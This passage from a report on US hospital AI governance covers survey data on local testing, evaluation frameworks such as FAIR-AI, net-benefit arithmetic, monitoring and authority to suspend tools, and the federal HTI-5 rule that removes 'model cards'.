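| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Over 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Uses the leading supplier of record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
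| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a health system made more difference than size. Hospitals with higher margins were also more likely to test locally in the 2023 survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. These are simple comparisons, and large, wealthy hospitals are also more likely to belong to a system, so the table cannot separate the effects of size, wealth and system membership.

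The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap. A hospital could count an evaluation that used its health system's data, even if the patients were at another site. The software might perform differently at the hospital itself, as the Epic sepsis model did when Wong and colleagues tested it in Michigan.

The survey's examples of accuracy were sensitivity and specificity. Measuring them locally would have exposed that model's poor predictions. But a hospital could measure both without finding out whether an alert reaches a nurse or whether a doctor acts on it.

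Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the association's 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. They found that 77% used generative AI and that visit-recording tools were the most common use of any kind, at 73%. They give no figures on local testing, and the 2024 figures cover only predictive models, so neither set of figures shows how many hospitals check the notes their AI scribes write.

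### Evidence requested by three frameworks

Several organisations have published advice on what to check. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Staff at Advocate Health, a large health system in the Southeast and Midwest, developed FAIR-AI, described in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Stanford Health Care's data scientists published their own assessment in 2024.

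| Framework | Model | Workflow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Suppliers' evidence and regular checks | Policies and training, with no set test | Monitoring and reports of safety incidents |
| FAIR-AI | Validation in proportion to risk | Review of how the tool fits into work, sometimes with a study | Weighing of benefit against harm, then monitoring |
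| Stanford | Accuracy and fairness | Simulation of what staff could do with the output | Estimate before use, with a plan to measure it afterwards |

The Joint Commission guidance is the broadest and least specific. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark for a product. The two organisations planned to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. The trade press was already discussing the certification rules by July 2026 (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). Certifying a hospital's procedures would not show whether any particular system works there.

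FAIR-AI asks whether a tool brings a net benefit, which reviewers can sometimes calculate. The usual formula subtracts false alarms from correct ones, after giving each false alarm a weight w that reflects its harm:

net benefit = (correct flags − w × false flags) ÷ number of patients

The program described earlier has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If a clinic would accept nine false alarms to find one ill patient, w is 1/9. When 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the program flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, so the net benefit is 80 − 90/9 = 70, equivalent to finding 70 ill patients with no false alarms. When only 10 of 1,000 are ill, it flags 8 correctly and 99 wrongly. The net benefit is then 8 − 99/9 = −3, so the clinic would do better without the program.

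This calculation is more informative than accuracy, but it assumes that somebody acts on every flag. The Stanford assessment therefore simulates the staff's capacity along with the model. Suppose a model flags 40 patients a day, 10 of whom would benefit from a visit, and a nurse can visit 20 of the 40 in no particular order. The nurse will reach about 5 of the 10. Improving the model so that 12 of the 40 would benefit raises this to about 6, while adding a second nurse instead raises it to 10. A hospital that tested only the model might pay to improve it when a second nurse would help more patients.

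### How common these requirements are

Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 19 governance frameworks for health systems. Eighteen covered validation or evaluation and 16 covered maintenance and monitoring, but only nine covered integration.

Those counts do not show how many frameworks require an end-to-end test, because a requirement for "validation" can apply to the model alone. The low figure for integration suggests that many frameworks include little on how a tool connects with the rest of the hospital.

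The frameworks also have little evidence behind them. Only six of the 19 came from primary studies. On a scale from 1 to 7, 14 scored 3 or lower for the methods used to develop them, and 17 scored 3 or lower for implementability, which includes feasibility, barriers and resources. Alami and colleagues rated seven as high quality, but they set the cutoff by dividing the frameworks into thirds, and a score of 53% was enough to qualify.

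### From request to monitoring

Advocate Health requires each AI tool to have a "business owner", who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical. To request the tool, the owner first fills in a form describing the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen and any evidence on performance, published or not. For an AI scribe, the owner might give doctors finishing their notes at night as the problem and a missed drug allergy as the worst case.

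Reviewers then use a short checklist for low-risk tools or an in-depth review, which covers validation, fairness, usefulness and legal compliance. They classify the tool and its proposed use as low, moderate or high risk. Difficult cases go to a committee with the authority to decide. The tool also gets a plan for monitoring it and informing its users, a label that summarises the main facts, and an entry in a central inventory. The hospital needs the inventory to know which tools to monitor.

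FAIR-AI does not cover physical medical devices with built-in AI, because the FDA already regulates them. This exclusion could leave a gap when a hospital connects such a device to other software. For example, a scanner that uses AI to reconstruct images would be exempt, while separate software that reads those images would not. The FDA does not review connections that a hospital makes itself, so the reviewers would have to include the scanner's output when they test the software.

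Generative AI is harder to review. Wells and colleagues write that traditional validation is often impossible for it, and they suggest user feedback and expert review instead. Both methods can mislead, as they did in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, where users and reviewers of the notes were more positive than the physicians who had examined the patients.

Stanford reported that its team assessed six proposed AI systems and that two went on to planning and implementation. The assessments therefore didn't simply approve every staff request, but this result doesn't prove that the two systems helped patients or that the other four would have failed. A review of documents also can't reveal problems that appear only after installation, such as the late alerts at Penda Health.

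### Monitoring and the authority to switch a system off

Most organisations monitor AI through manual audits and periodic reviews instead of automated dashboards, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI). IHI advises health systems to set at least a schedule, the metrics that must be reported, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep the tool. For an AI scribe, a hospital might have a doctor compare 50 recordings with their signed notes every month and reconsider the product if more than two notes contain a serious error.

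Individual hospitals are slow to detect rare failures through their own monitoring, so a shared method would help. At a conference on 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI wants to measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices, and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals. The project has no results yet, but it could help answer a question in the FDA's August discussion paper about who should do such monitoring.

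*ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported in August that ECRI's network for reporting medical device problems now also accepts reports of AI errors. By November it had begun to receive them. These reports can alert one hospital to a fault that another has found, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the software ran without trouble and staff can report only the failures they notice. For example, if the stroke system described earlier fails to send an alert, nothing may prompt staff to report it.

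Schabacker also questioned whether requiring a clinician to check the output offers much protection. A hospital can require a doctor to look at an X-ray that software has interpreted, but a quick glance may catch few errors. The hospital needs to define what the doctor should check and audit how often the check works, for example by inserting known errors into test cases and counting how many the doctors find.

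Before introducing a tool, hospitals should also settle who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management divides this into three decisions: overriding the software for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and allowing it back into use. A nurse may need to override the software within seconds. Allowing it back into use requires more evidence, because restarting it without finding the cause of a fault could expose more patients to the same fault. The publication suggests drills to test the plan. A drill for the stroke system could show whether doctors still read scans promptly when no alerts arrive.

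### Practical obstacles

Hospitals often cannot see the output of each component in the products they buy. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, only four of five commercial scribes produced transcripts. A hospital using the fifth could find a wrong drug in a note but could not tell whether the error came from the speech recogniser or the drafting model. It also could not run a component substitution test without a way to feed in a corrected transcript. Buyers have the most influence before they sign, so the contract is the natural place to secure test access, logs of each component's output, and permission to share results with other hospitals.

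Many hospitals also lack the staff for these checks. FAIR-AI requires at least one person with data science training to be accountable for reviews. In a 2025 survey of members of a finance association, only 18% of health systems reported a mature AI programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Three quarters of those had annual patient revenue above $1 billion, but only half said they had enough resources.

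If an expert needs ten minutes to judge a case, replaying 200 cases takes about 33 hours. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of 9.4 kinds of use, so one replay for each would take more than 300 hours, not counting silent trials or retests after updates. Health systems can spread this work across many hospitals, which may help explain why their member hospitals test more.

Record software is another constraint, because it can determine what data a tool receives, when the data arrive and where the output appears. A sepsis model might perform well on stored data but give late warnings if the record system sends it new laboratory results only once an hour. The hospital may be unable to change the interface between the two systems, even after finding the delay in testing.

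Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic's records were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than those using other suppliers, after adjusting for characteristics such as size and system membership. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied only on their record supplier's tools. Buying from one company may mean fewer incompatible interfaces, but it leaves the hospital with fewer alternatives if a tool performs poorly in testing. Among hospitals that used AI for clinical decision support, 41% combined their record supplier's tools with others, so they may have to test how the tools work together.

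### The end of federal "model cards"

Since January 2025, federal rules have required certified health record systems that include a predictive tool to show users 31 facts about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it was trained on, and how well it performed in validation. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The requirement applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a hospital could not count on it for a product bought separately.

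On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes these "model cards". Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the total savings at $1.55 billion. The rule cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria; the original proposal would have cut 34. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

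Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that when ONC proposed the change, it argued that the cards had not demonstrated clinical usefulness. The objection has some force, because a card is component evidence and a developer's figures may not hold at another hospital, as happened with Epic's sepsis model. But Wong and colleagues recognised that model's shortfall partly by comparing the developer's figures with their own. A card also helps a hospital decide what to test, for example by showing that the developer validated the model only on adults.

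Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Schabacker urged them to do so three weeks after the rule appeared, comparing the disclosure he wants to a nutrition label. A large health system can probably insist on this disclosure, but an independent hospital has less bargaining power. It is also less likely to have tested the model itself, so it may have no evidence from either the developer or its own tests.

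ONC wants the wider rule to allow for standard connections between record systems and outside software. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it intends to favour connections that "move beyond read-only interactions", which would let outside software do more than retrieve data. This could give hospitals more suppliers to choose from and reduce the record companies' control over interfaces. But if one company's tool can write to a patient's record, another company's tool may later use that entry as input, and the hospital will have another connection to test.
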